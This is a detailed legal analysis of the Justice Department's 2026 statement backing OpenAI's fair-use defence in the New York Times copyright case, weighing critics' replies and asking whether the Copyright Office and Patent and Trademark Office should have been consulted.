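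The government's role in the Google case was also different. Both sides wanted Chin to approve the settlement, and many of the copyright owners it would bind were absent, so he needed outsiders to point out its faults. In the OpenAI case, both sides are well funded and are arguing fair use before Stein, and the department has joined one of them. In its Google statements, the department never said whether the scanning was fair use. It said only that Google had tried to stay on "colorable" fair use ground before the settlement.

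In both cases the department told the court to leave major changes in copyright to Congress. In 2010 it opposed a change that would have let a technology company sell books without first asking the copyright owners. In 2026 it opposed market dilution, the theory that Judge Chhabria raised in *Kadrey*.

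## What the department argued, and how its critics answer

The department asks Judge Stein to consider the training of a language model separately from anything the finished model writes, and most of its 19-page argument depends on that separation. For simplicity, it discusses only the Times and OpenAI, but a footnote extends the argument to every party in the litigation, including the book authors. The news publishers responded on 28 September. The Copyright Alliance, a trade group for copyright owners, addresses many of the same questions in a brief opposing OpenAI's and Microsoft's request for summary judgment. Matthew Sag agrees with most of what the department wrote, but he offers some of the most useful criticism of it.

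### The national interest

The U.S. Department of Justice first argues that if American law made AI models much harder to build, foreign adversaries with no such law would gain a security advantage. It cites a 2022 warning by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, that failing to adopt AI could hinder national security, because the armed forces and intelligence services can use it to analyse intelligence, improve drones and suggest where to aim missiles. Foreign adversaries want the same capabilities.

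These are reasons to want a strong AI industry, but they do not show that the industry needs free use of copyrighted text. To show that, the department has to establish that licensing would hold developers back. In footnote 13 it takes no position on whether a licensing regime would be "financially or logistically feasible". It claims only that paid licences would "at least hamper innovation" and put American companies at a disadvantage against rivals in countries that do not consistently respect US intellectual property. These claims leave open whether the damage would be serious or slight.

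The department also argues that licensing threatens competition. It says only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees, which would leave them with an oligopoly on training. Much of the money would go to established publishers because they have published so much text. The department says the fees would therefore amount to "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". It argues that models developers can train freely would instead help smaller publications. A writer who cannot pay a photographer could generate a picture, and a chatbot could point readers towards sources that dissent from the mainstream.

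According to PayAuthors, the news publishers reply that licensing fees are small compared with what AI developers already spend, and that licences already exist. The Next Web (2026) reports that Graham James, a spokesperson for the Times, said the administration is siding with a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies, which simply need to pay fairly for the content that makes their products possible. This is a good answer for OpenAI and Microsoft, but it is less convincing for start-ups, since a fee that OpenAI would hardly notice might keep a new company out of the market. But the department does not estimate what licences would cost, so its warning about entry barriers is hard to test.

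The Copyright Alliance cites several deals as evidence that licensing works. OpenAI signed agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer in 2023, the Times itself licensed material to Amazon in May 2025, and Princeton University Press made an AI licensing deal in August 2026. The department partly anticipated this reply, noting in footnote 13 that publishers can sell developers access to live or paywalled articles whether or not training is fair use. A deal is therefore weak evidence of a market for training unless the developer paid for permission to train, and not just for a steady supply of new articles.

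Sag thinks the department should have pressed the point harder. Collective licensing can handle millions of rights, as the American society ASCAP does for songs, but he does not believe it could handle billions. The widely reported deals cover a tiny fraction of the text that the most advanced models need. He expects developers to keep buying access to some valuable collections, such as Reddit's discussions, but sees no prospect of a market for the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used in training. If he is right, a licensing rule would leave developers with much less text to train on, but if the publishers are right, developers would pay and carry on much as before. The department takes no position on whether licensing is feasible, so it does not have to prove Sag's claim, but its policy case is much weaker without that claim.

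### Training as a transformative use

Under the first fair use factor, the department compares the purpose of the copying with that of the original. The Times publishes articles to inform or entertain readers, while OpenAI copies them to build an interactive model, using them as a source of statistical patterns in vocabulary, syntax and knowledge. The department considers these purposes different in kind, and so calls training "exceedingly transformative". It gives little weight to the money OpenAI makes from its models, since most of the uses Congress listed in section 107, such as news reporting, are usually for profit too.

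The department supports the comparison with two precedents involving Google. In *Google v. Oracle*, Google had copied part of the Java programming platform exactly, so that programmers who already knew its commands could use them to write software for Android phones. The Supreme Court held that this was fair use, partly because it helped programmers create new products. The department argues that if exact copying for that purpose was transformative, so is copying an article to teach a model how language works. It cites *Authors Guild v. Google* for the principle that copying a whole work can be fair if the public does not get the whole work as a result. In a footnote, it uses the same principle to address the third factor, arguing that although OpenAI copied entire articles, training by itself does not show them to anyone.

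Sag calls this reasoning "hardly radical". Courts accepted much the same argument for search engines, plagiarism detectors and the reverse engineering of software. In each case, a computer had to copy expression as an intermediate step but did not ordinarily pass it on to the public. Sag, who has written about such technologies since 2009, calls this non-expressive use.

The Copyright Alliance denies that training serves a transformative purpose, and adds that such a purpose would not settle the case anyway. It also tries to distinguish the older precedents. This is easiest with *Google v. Oracle*, which concerned functional computer code. After that decision, the Second Circuit revised its ruling in the Warhol case and remarked that the unusual setting of computer code might make the Supreme Court's conclusions less applicable elsewhere. Judge Stein has to take that remark seriously. *Authors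 Guild v. Google* is harder to distinguish, since the copying there involved whole books. But Google's search tool showed people which books contained a phrase, and might lead them to buy one, whereas a reader who gets a full answer about the news from a chatbot may have no reason to open the newspaper.

The critics rely mainly on the Supreme Court's decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*. The Court held that the first factor favoured the photographer, Lynn Goldsmith, because the foundation had licensed Warhol's picture for much the same purpose as she licensed her photographs, to illustrate magazine stories about Prince. Warhol's new style and meaning did not outweigh that. The Copyright Alliance says the decision significantly undermines the fair use rulings on which OpenAI and Microsoft rely. In a brief filed with the Writers Guild of America West and other groups in the Ross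 Intelligence appeal, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity argued that under *Warhol* a commercial use with substantially the same purpose as the original "weighs sharply" against fair use.

The department also cites *Warhol*, but mainly for the rule that courts must examine each use separately. It does not discuss what the Court held about Warhol's purpose. The omission is significant because the comparison between OpenAI's purpose and the Times's depends on how a judge describes them. If a judge describes OpenAI's purpose as adjusting a model's internal values, it has nothing in common with journalism, but if the judge describes it as selling a product that tells people what is happening in the world, it has a good deal in common with the Times's.

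In the Ross case, both courts judged the purpose of the use by looking at the product Ross was building. Judge Bibas found that the use was not transformative because Ross wanted the headnotes to help it build a rival product, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The Third Circuit agreed that the purposes were highly similar. The department filed its statement four weeks before that decision, so the statement does not address it. Before the appeals court ruled, Ross brought the statement to its attention. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports that Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support Ross's defence. The text of the statement partly supports that reply, since the department is defending general-purpose models that can do many things a newspaper cannot, while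 Ross had built a direct rival to Westlaw.

Commentators disagree about how far the Ross decision extends. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the Copyright Alliance's view. Authors Alliance, a group that promotes wide access to authors' work, takes the opposite side and complains in the title of *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court did fair use a disservice. Before the argument, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had pointed out that headnotes are relatively uncreative and that Ross competed more directly with its source than the large AI companies do. Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". OpenAI can cite this description to argue that the court made no new rule for AI, and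 the publishers can cite it to argue that AI developers get no special treatment. Copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

The department probably has the better argument on the first factor for a general-purpose language model. Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about much else, but both found training highly transformative. The Times replies that Supreme Court and Second Circuit precedents should govern the case, not recent lower-court rulings, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). If the court agrees, the department's best quotations would carry less weight, and so would Chhabria's remarks on market dilution, which are among the most helpful any court has written for the plaintiffs.

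### Separating training from outputs

The department next argues that the court should judge training separately from the model's outputs. It again relies on *Authors Guild v. Google*, in which the Second Circuit separately considered and approved Google's search function, the snippets it showed to users and the digital copies it let libraries download. The department concedes that a chatbot may go beyond fair use if it reconstructs an article and gives it to the public, but argues that any legal problems such an output causes should have no bearing on training.

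This step matters a great deal to OpenAI because, under the department's approach, the Times's examples of regurgitated articles could support a claim about particular outputs but could not help show that OpenAI needed permission to train the models.

Sag agrees that training and output are separate uses but finds the argument "a little bit too categorical". He imagines a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that, whenever anyone uses it, writes new stories closely reproducing J.K. Rowling's characters, settings and plots. He says it would be very artificial to claim that those stories reveal nothing about the copying that made the model possible. He thinks courts should analyse the two uses separately but consider a developer's conduct at the output stage when they judge training. He doubts that OpenAI would mind conceding this, because a model that reliably reconstructed its training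 data would be an extremely expensive way to make copies.

Sag's version would still leave the publishers with a difficult case on verbatim copying. He gives little weight to articles extracted under abnormal conditions and is concerned only with models that infringe in large volumes in ordinary use. OpenAI's expert found that verbatim copying was very rare. If that finding survives the publishers' challenge, it would be hard to describe copying as the normal result of training.

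The department needs something like Sag's version for its own argument. To show that training is transformative, it points to the emails a model can edit, the passages it can translate and the skits it can write, all of which are outputs. A judge who counts useful outputs in favour of training has no obvious reason to ignore harmful ones. The department could answer that the useful outputs show why OpenAI trained the model, while a regurgitated article is a malfunction. That distinction is reasonable for rare verbatim copies, but it works less well for ordinary answers to questions about the news, which are part of what the product is for.

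The Second Circuit also considered the possible consequences of Google's copying. The plaintiffs had argued that hackers might break into Google's stored scans and release the books. The court found this concern legitimate in principle but rejected the argument because the evidence showed that Google's security was good. A court following that approach could ask what OpenAI did to stop its models from releasing the articles they were trained on, even when the use in question is training. In *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly contrasts the department's isolation of training with the Copyright Office's more fact-intensive approach, which takes output safeguards into account.

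### Market harm and market dilution

On the fourth factor, the department starts from the Second Circuit's statement that only "significant substitutive competition" counts, and that some loss of sales is not enough. It argues that a copy OpenAI uses only for training cannot substitute for an article, because no reader sees it.

The department further argues that even if a model's outputs compete with news articles, the competition does not count unless the outputs are substantially similar to the articles. Substantial similarity, the ordinary test for infringement, requires the later work to share a significant amount of the original's protected expression. Anyone may use facts, ideas and genres. The department quotes a 2012 decision by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, which observed that no poet can claim copyright in the form of a sonnet or a limerick.

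If this is right, it rules out market dilution, the theory Judge Chhabria set out in *Kadrey*. A judge normally compares one original with one later work, and similarity matters because a very different work is unlikely to replace the original. Chhabria thought language models change this. A developer can copy a large library of novels to train a model, and people can then use the model to produce enormous numbers of new novels. The new books need not resemble the old ones, but together they could take so many sales that human authors have much less incentive to write.

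The department calls Chhabria's application of the fourth factor "deeply flawed". It says he treated training and output as a single continuous use and counted any work in the same genre as a substitute. It also emphasizes that he developed the theory without proper briefing from the parties and acknowledged that such harm had never made a difference in an earlier case.

The department argues that, by Chhabria's logic, Joan Didion should have been liable to Ernest Hemingway every time she published. As a teenager, Didion typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked, and she later named him as the greatest influence on her writing. That logic would treat her training and her writing as one use, and her books competed with those of other authors.

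The Didion example misrepresents Chhabria's theory. He was concerned with the scale of the competition, and one novelist cannot flood the market for fiction. He also required evidence of harm, and ruled for Meta because the authors had not supplied any. He had already answered a similar analogy from Judge Alsup, who compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. A child who learns from books, Chhabria replied, is nothing like a product that lets one person generate countless competing works with very little time or creativity. The Didion example is more useful as an argument that the theory needs a limit. If dissimilar works can count as market harm, courts need a way to decide how many are too many, and Chhabria did not specify exactly what the limit is.

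The department relies on *Copyright Dilution Under Constitutional Scrutiny*, a 2026 article by the law professor Edward Lee, for its point about genres. Lee also runs ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website on AI copyright cases that published a summary of the statement soon after the department filed it. He discloses on the site's page about the Ross appeal, *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence*, that he took part in a brief by copyright professors supporting Ross. In the same appeal, Sag co-wrote a brief that made the department's point about competition. This does not make either scholar wrong, but the statement, Lee's article and the website are not three independent sources for the same objection to dilution.

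Lee had taken this position well before the department did. In Senate testimony soon after *Kadrey*, Lee (2025) rejected Chhabria's suggestion about dilution and Alsup's about pirated books, calling both dicta. He cited the Supreme Court's caution in *Google v. Oracle* against answering more than a dispute requires when technology is changing quickly. The department's request may conflict with that caution, since it asks Judge Stein to reject "any argument" that training on copyrighted texts violates copyright law.

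Supporters of dilution can point out that Section 107 tells courts to consider the effect of the use on the "potential market for or value of" the work, and does not mention similarity. They can also reply that similarity is already present, because the plaintiffs are suing over the copies OpenAI made for training, and those were identical to the articles. On this view, the only remaining question is what harm the copying caused, and a flood of cheap competing text is one possible harm. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity told the Third Circuit that dilution is a "recognized and compelling" harm in AI training cases, although "recognized" overstates the standing of a theory that had only recently appeared in dicta.

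The department and Chhabria disagree about what must connect the copying to the harm. The department says a reader must turn to the copy because it contains the author's expression, while Chhabria thinks it is enough that the developer used that expression to build a model that draws readers away from the author. The department's rule fits better with older cases, in which courts refused to protect authors from competition as such. But no defendant in those cases had copied millions of works to produce the competition, so they do not entirely settle the question.

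The news publishers have tried to gather evidence of this kind of harm. In September 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI disclose how its models help "pink slime" sites, which are fake news outlets that publish low-quality articles. According to Bloomberg Law's *Newspapers Demand OpenAI Disclose ChatGPT Use For 'Pink Slime'* (2025), they said these sites had multiplied since ChatGPT and similar tools arrived, taking traffic and revenue from reputable publishers. Even if Judge Stein accepts the dilution theory, the publishers would have to connect those losses to the use of copyrighted articles in training, since people could presumably fill fake news sites using a model that wasn't trained on Times articles.

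They also argue that if some developers pay for training licences, a developer that trains without one deprives the publisher of a fee. This harm does not depend on similarity or dilution. The Copyright Alliance cites two Second Circuit decisions, both of which bind Judge Stein. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the court held that an oil company's photocopying of journal articles for a researcher was not fair use, partly because publishers had a workable way to license such copies. In *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018), it ruled against a service that recorded television broadcasts and let clients search and watch clips, even though it found the service somewhat transformative.

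The department cites neither case. It treats licensing fees as a matter of national policy and does not say whether the loss of a fee counts as harm under the fourth factor. It could have adopted the answer given by Alsup and Chhabria, who both refused to count lost training fees. Counting them is circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles it to charge one. The Second Circuit acknowledged this problem in *Texaco* and responded by counting only markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Under that test, evidence about real licensing deals could matter considerably. The department's failure to discuss it is probably the largest gap in its legal argument.

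As a fallback, the department argues that the public benefits of training, which *Google v. Oracle* allows courts to consider, outweigh any loss to publishers. This argument gives its concern for the national interest a legal role. It says security officials can use models to analyse the facts in news reports, and writers can use them to draft stories, songs and film scripts. It adds that writers at the Times use models to help them plan and edit articles, though the news report it cites is about a stern warning from the paper to its freelancers about using AI. It also describes how Andy Masley, an independent writer, used a model and his background as a physics teacher to challenge the Times's reporting on data centres' water use.

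Language models have large benefits, but if developers could build similar models with licensed text, the benefit of copying without permission would be much smaller than the benefit of the models themselves. In footnote 13, the department declines to say whether developers could do this. Sag would be surprised if a court cited the broader national arguments as its reason for interpreting section 107 a particular way, but not if those arguments influenced the decision without being cited.

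### An example with one article

Suppose the Times publishes an investigation into a chain of nursing homes, and OpenAI copies the article, with millions of others, to train a model. The department would consider this fair use because the purpose is to build a general tool and the copying doesn't show the article to any reader. The publishers would say that OpenAI copied the article for a commercial product that competes with theirs, when it could have bought a licence. The department's argument is easier to make if Judge Stein considers only the act of copying, but the publishers' case gets stronger if he also considers what OpenAI meant to do with the finished model.

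A year later, a user asks about the nursing homes and the chatbot prints eight paragraphs of the article word for word. The Times alleges that ChatGPT sometimes does this, according to a report on Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment website. The department would treat the answer as a separate use, to be judged on its own facts. The answer might well infringe, but the training would remain fair. The publishers see the answer as both an infringement and evidence that the model can substitute for the newspaper. Sag would want to know how often this happens in normal use. He would see little reason to think differently about the training if the user had tried dozens of strange prompts to get the text.

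Another user asks for a short account of the scandal, and the chatbot gives the main facts in new words. The user is satisfied and never visits the Times. The two sides disagree most about this case. The department would say that it doesn't involve copyright, because copyright doesn't protect facts and the wording is new. The publishers would struggle to claim that this answer alone infringes, since a rival newspaper may also report facts that the Times uncovered. But they could still argue that the lost visit is a harm caused by training. Under Chhabria's theory, a judge could consider that harm if there was evidence that such answers reduced the market for news on a large scale.

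The example becomes harder if the chatbot retrieved the article from the Times's website that morning and used it to write the answer, because a ruling on training would not cover retrieval. Retrieval may be a more serious threat than training to a news publisher, whose product loses much of its value within days.

### Limits on the remedy

In footnote 15, the department argues that if OpenAI loses over some of its outputs, the court should order only what is necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. In its view, a "tiny sliver" of outputs that reconstruct articles would not justify a remedy that shut down other outputs or the training itself, or that threatened the company with massive liability. The department also notes that OpenAI says it has taken steps to prevent its models from reproducing substantial parts of the works it trains them on.

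The worry about a drastic order has some basis, since the Times asked the court in its original complaint to order the destruction of models and training sets that incorporated its work. The department argues that a remedy should go no further than necessary, and cites *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court restricted injunctions that protect people outside the lawsuit. That case is an imperfect fit, because an order to withdraw a model would be meant to protect the plaintiffs' own articles, even though it would affect everyone who uses the model. The department could have made the same point with *Salinger v. Colting* (2010), in which the Second Circuit held that a copyright owner must justify an injunction and does not get one automatically.

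The footnote is less persuasive about damages. *CASA* concerned injunctions, while Congress set the range of statutory damages for copyright infringement. The owner of a qualifying work can generally claim at least $750 for it, however many times the defendant copied it. The publishers say 10.8 million works are at stake. If all of them qualified and a court found that OpenAI had infringed every one, the minimum would be $8.1 billion. If the court found only a few hundred infringing outputs, it would apply the same range to far fewer works, so the existing rules already achieve much of what the department wants. They would not protect OpenAI from an enormous award if training itself was the infringement, and the department gives no separate argument for limiting damages in that case.

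### What the department leaves undecided

The department limits its argument to training and takes no position on how OpenAI acquired and stored its data, as IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security* (2026) notes. It also declines to say whether any particular output infringes, and it does not address retrieval or the claims that OpenAI removed authors' names and other identifying information. Its second footnote states that the government did not authorise or consent to anything the defendants did. That matters because, under another federal law, if a company copies a work for the government and with its consent, the copyright owner has to sue the government instead of the company.

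The department did not address pirated copies, and this omission may have the greatest practical effect. The book authors allege that OpenAI downloaded their books from pirate libraries. In their response, the news publishers object that the department did not engage with the Copyright Office's views on copying from such sources. The Copyright Alliance argues that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use, and cites *NXIVM v. Ross Institute* (2004). In that case, the Second Circuit counted the defendants' bad faith in obtaining a confidential manual against them, but still found that their fair use defence was likely to succeed. Under that decision, Judge Stein may consider where OpenAI got its copies but need not rule against the company on that ground. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court later expressed doubt about whether bad faith has any role in the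 analysis.

The department's insistence that each use be judged separately could hurt OpenAI. Judge Alsup judged the uses separately in *Bartz*, where he approved the training but not the pirated library. Judge Stein could do the same without rejecting anything the department has told him. The department relies on his April 2025 account of the models, in which a developer first collects the works and then trains on them. If he treated the collection as a separate use, the department's statement would not help him decide whether it was fair.

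## Whether the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office should have been consulted

The Justice Department probably did file its statement without consulting the Copyright Office or the Patent and Trademark Office, as the House Democrats take for granted. Whether it should have consulted both is a harder question than they assume, because no statute required it to do so.

### The evidence

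The main public evidence is still the Axios article of 19 September, in which Fischer and Kerry Flynn attributed their account of the offices' surprise to "sources". They did not say how many sources they had, or whether those people worked at the two offices, at the Justice Department or for one side in the lawsuit. Someone at the Copyright Office might know first-hand whether it had received a draft, while a publisher's lobbyist would be repeating what someone else had said. The lawmakers' letter adds little confirmation, because they wrote it two months after the article appeared and Fischer does not report that they had a source of their own.

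The text of the statement is consistent with the article. Its signature block lists only Justice Department lawyers. The department never mentions the Patent and Trademark Office, and mentions the Copyright Office only to reject its reasoning. Agencies can help with a brief without being credited, so this is weak evidence that the Patent and Trademark Office was not involved. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the Copyright Office, which is unlikely to have helped write a footnote attacking its own work.

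Fischer and Flynn considered the lack of coordination "notable, but not shocking". They compared it with the department's antitrust settlement with Live Nation and Ticketmaster, which a small group of department lawyers decided on. The Wall Street Journal had reported that career attorneys on that case learned of the settlement when the court did. If the department's leaders did not tell their own trial lawyers about a settlement, they could easily have filed a brief without telling another agency. The comparison makes the report of surprise more believable, but also suggests that the department may have skipped the two offices out of habit.

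Neither office, then, is likely to have seen the statement before the department filed it. There is much less evidence for the broader claim that the department never sought either office's views on AI training.

### What the statutes require

Fischer writes that the law requires the two offices to provide "impartial input on copyright issues". She is right that they have to give advice, but that does not mean the Justice Department has to ask for it.

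Section 701 of Title 17, *The Copyright Office*, requires the Register of Copyrights to advise Congress on copyright, "provide information and assistance to Federal departments and agencies and the Judiciary", conduct studies, and take part in international meetings. This list of duties, which Congress added in 1998, applies only to the Register. It does not specify when a department should seek her help, and it does not include the word "impartial".

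Congress used similar language for the Patent and Trademark Office in section 2 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code. The office "shall advise" the president, through the Secretary of Commerce, on intellectual property policy, and must also advise federal departments and agencies. "Impartial" is a doubtful description of this office because it works under the policy direction of the Secretary, a member of the president's cabinet.

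The same section shows that Congress requires consultation explicitly when it wants to. The Director of the Patent and Trademark Office "shall consult with the Register of Copyrights on all copyright and related matters" when using the powers the section grants. The Director must also consult the head of the General Services Administration, which manages federal property, about certain purchases and buildings. Congress wrote no such requirement for the Attorney General, and a court would probably assume that it meant to leave him free of one.

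The Director's duty helps the lawmakers in one respect. If the department had asked the Patent and Trademark Office for advice on AI training, the Director would have had to consult the Register before answering, so a single request should have reached both offices.

Congress required advice on copyright in general, not on each brief, and the Register had already given hers in a long public report. A lawyer could still fairly object that, in practice, a duty to advise is worthless if departments file briefs in secret, because an office cannot comment on a document it does not know about. The lawmakers do not appear to claim that the department broke the law. They ask for "assurance that the proper processes and procedures were followed", so they assume that some procedure exists. Any such procedure would come from the department's own practice, not from these two statutes.

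### Past practice in copyright cases

Past cases support the lawmakers better than the statutes do. The Copyright Office helped with the Google Books statements of 2009 and 2010, and it has also worked on Supreme Court briefs. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), its report on AI training, the Office writes that it "contributes to formulating U.S. government positions in major fair use cases" and cites the government's briefs in *Google v. Oracle* (2020) and *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2022). The first brief was filed under President Trump and the second under President Biden, so the Office has had this role under administrations of both parties.

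The government supported the copyright owner in both cases, losing *Google v. Oracle* and winning *Warhol*. In 2026 the department based much of its argument on *Google v. Oracle*, where the government had argued for the other side with the Copyright Office's help. It could properly do so, because a Supreme Court ruling is law whichever side the government took. But even without the 2025 report, the department's lawyers could have guessed from these cases that the office might not like their brief.

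This record has limits as a precedent. The office was describing its own importance in a footnote about its expertise, and it claimed a role only in "major" cases. Both of its examples come from the Supreme Court. The clearest trial-court example is the Google Books case, which is not enough on its own to establish a rule.

There is even less evidence about the Patent and Trademark Office. It has worked with the Copyright Office on AI policy, and in December 2022 the heads of the two offices wrote jointly to the leaders of the Senate's intellectual property subcommittee. This is a good reason to think the Patent and Trademark Office had something useful to say about AI and copyright, but it doesn't show that the Justice Department usually consulted that office before filing in a trial court.

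### The Copyright Office's report on AI training

The Copyright Office began its study in August 2023 with a public notice. The Office asked how developers collect and use copyrighted works, how fair use applies and what licences are available, and it received more than 10,000 comments.

Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues* records that the office released the report in that form on 9 May 2025. The office explained that members of Congress and others had been asking for the report, and promised a final version "in the near future" with no substantive changes expected. More than a year later, Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* still described formal publication as a possibility, and in September 2026 the department cited the pre-publication text. The delay makes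 it easier for an opponent to dismiss the report as unfinished, although the office has never withdrawn it.

The Copyright Office's report identified the points at which a developer copies works and discussed how the four fair use factors apply to different kinds of training. It did not give an opinion on any pending lawsuit. According to Lowenstein Sandler, at one end of the range, fair use may protect noncommercial research or analysis that does not let anyone reproduce protected expression. At the other, it is unlikely to protect a developer that copies expressive works from pirate sources to generate unrestricted, competing content, especially when licences are reasonably available. OpenAI's models probably fall between these extremes, so the report alone does not settle the New York case.

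On the first factor, the office accepted that training a general-purpose model on a large and varied collection will often be transformative, but said how transformative depends on what the model does and how the developer deploys it. It also thought that knowingly using pirated copies should count against a developer but not by itself decide whether the use is fair. On the second factor, it took the conventional view that copying a novel is harder to justify than copying a factual work.

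The Copyright Office thought that copying whole works would ordinarily weigh against a developer under the third fair use factor, but less heavily if the developer had effective safeguards to stop the model from giving protected text to the public. This position is closer to the Second Circuit's reasoning about Google's book scanning than to a rule against copying entire works.

Under the fourth factor, the office considered lost sales, lost licensing fees and market dilution, then the public benefits of training. It acknowledged that dilution was a new question but concluded that courts could count it even when a model's output did not copy any particular work. It saw voluntary licensing markets developing and suggested that collective arrangements could fill any gaps.

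The Copyright Office and the Justice Department agree on more than footnote 17 suggests. Both think training can be highly transformative, and neither claims that every use of a model is lawful. They disagree mainly about whether a judge considering the training should also look at sources, safeguards and licences.

### Footnote 17

The U.S. Department of Justice discusses the report in a single footnote to its attack on *Kadrey v. Meta*. After noting that Judge Chhabria cited no case for market dilution, the department adds that the Register "appeared to endorse a similar theory". It declines to defer to her, citing *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves. It calls her analysis "threadbare" because, it says, she ignored "all the caselaw" on judging each use separately and on what kind of market effect counts.

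The criticism is partly fair. Only about two of the report's more than one hundred pages cover market dilution, a theory that could make most commercial training unlawful. But the department exaggerates when it says that the Register ignored all the relevant cases. In a section called "Identifying the Use", the office addressed how to define the use a court is judging. Unlike the department, it concluded that a court should also consider the overall use for which the developer is training the model.

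The department undercuts its other charge, that the Register ignored the case law, in the same footnote. It acknowledges that the report quotes *Campbell*, the Supreme Court's parody case, on whether widespread conduct like the defendant's would substantially harm the market for the original. The department replies that such harm must still arise from the specific use and come from works similar enough to substitute for the original, which is a serious argument about how to read *Campbell*.

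The department's omissions are a bigger problem. The department cites only pages 64 and 65 of the report. The section on lost licensing fees begins on page 66 and is about twice as long as the one on dilution. The department doesn't respond to that section or to the office's discussion of pirated sources. A judge who read only the statement might think the Copyright Office's case against some AI training depended on a single untested theory.

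The footnote also refers to Shira Perlmutter, without naming her, as the Register "who is currently challenging her removal". Her dispute with the administration may be a large part of why the department did not consult her, but it has no bearing on whether she read the fair use cases correctly.

### Shira Perlmutter's dismissal

President Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden, on 8 May 2025, and the Copyright Office released its report the next day. Within days the administration also moved to dismiss Perlmutter. It named Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, acting Librarian. Another Justice Department official, Paul Perkins, claimed to be the new Register.

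The timing raised the suspicion that Perlmutter lost her job because of the report. The office released the report after Hayden's dismissal, so its leaders may also have hurried it out because they expected to be dismissed next. Both explanations fit the dates, and both could be true.

Perlmutter sued, contending that only the Librarian of Congress can remove a Register and that Blanche was not lawfully serving as acting Librarian when he tried to remove her. Her lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson describe these two grounds in *Supreme Court Leaves in Place Injunction*. Timothy Kelly, a federal trial judge in Washington, denied her requests for temporary relief three times. He issued the third denial on 20 August 2025, again because she had not shown irreparable harm, according to Publishers Weekly's *On Third Attempt, Copyright Chief Again Denied Injunctive Relief*.

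The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed with him. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026) reports that the court found the situation "genuinely extraordinary" and ordered the government to let her serve while the case continued. The administration asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court punts on Trump bid to fire register of copyrights* reported that the justices deferred a decision until they had ruled on the dismissals of a Federal Trade Commission member and of Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. On 30 June 2026 they refused the administration's request in two sentences. They left open whether the president can remove officials from within the Library, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026).

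The day after that ruling, Reid, in *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*, suggested that the administration seemed to have lost interest in the case as the fight over AI and fair use drew less attention. But the department filed its statement in New York two months later. Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal* reports that the administration has also urged the D.C. Circuit to let it remove Perlmutter during her appeal, arguing that the Supreme Court's decision protecting Cook does not entitle her to stay.

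The Justice Department had an awkward relationship with the Copyright Office, which the lawmakers say it should have consulted. The department's lawyers were defending the attempt to dismiss the Register of Copyrights, and the authority of the department's current head to dismiss her was in dispute. The dispute is a plausible reason, unrelated to OpenAI or Microsoft, for not sending her a draft. But it hardly makes the department look impartial, because a personnel dispute is a poor reason to go without advice on copyright.

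### Which branch the office belongs to

The Library of Congress formally works for the legislative branch, as Roll Call notes, and under section 701 the Librarian appoints and supervises the Register. But in the U.S. Solicitor General's *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (2025), the government called the Register an executive officer and accused the courts of interfering with the president's power to remove her. Calling her an executive officer has some basis in the statute, because she issues regulations as well as advising Congress, and her official actions are subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions.

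If Perlmutter is an executive officer, the president can overrule her, and the department can present a single position for the executive branch even if she objects. Showing her a draft would then be ordinary coordination, and failing to do so would look like poor management. If she belongs to the legislative branch, the department had no more reason to clear its brief with her than with a congressional committee. But the lawmakers would then have better grounds to resent a footnote that dismisses the work of Congress's own adviser.

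The government's positions in the two cases are compatible but awkward to hold together. If the Register is an executive officer, as the government argues in Washington, then the executive branch published one view of market dilution in May 2025 and attacked it in New York less than sixteen months later. Administrations may change their minds, and a court need not defer to either view. But a reader of the statement would not learn from footnote 17 that the government had contradicted itself on its own theory.

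No similar dispute exists over the Patent and Trademark Office, which is plainly part of the executive branch.

### The department's best defence and the lawmakers' best reply

If the department did not consult the two offices, Blanche has not publicly explained why. His best defence would be that no law required consultation and that Congress put the Attorney General in charge of the government's litigation. The Copyright Office had already published its contrary opinion in a report, in far more detail than it could have given in a meeting, and the department had read that report closely enough to cite one of its footnotes. He could add that a clear argument helps a judge more than a compromise between disagreeing agencies would.

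This fully answers any claim that the department acted unlawfully, but it is a weaker defence of the department's judgement. The Copyright Office's report was almost sixteen months old and predated both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The office had written that it would monitor developments and decide whether to revisit its conclusions. After two federal judges found training highly transformative, the office might have moved towards the department's position or decided that Chhabria's opinion confirmed its own, and the department could not have known which without asking.

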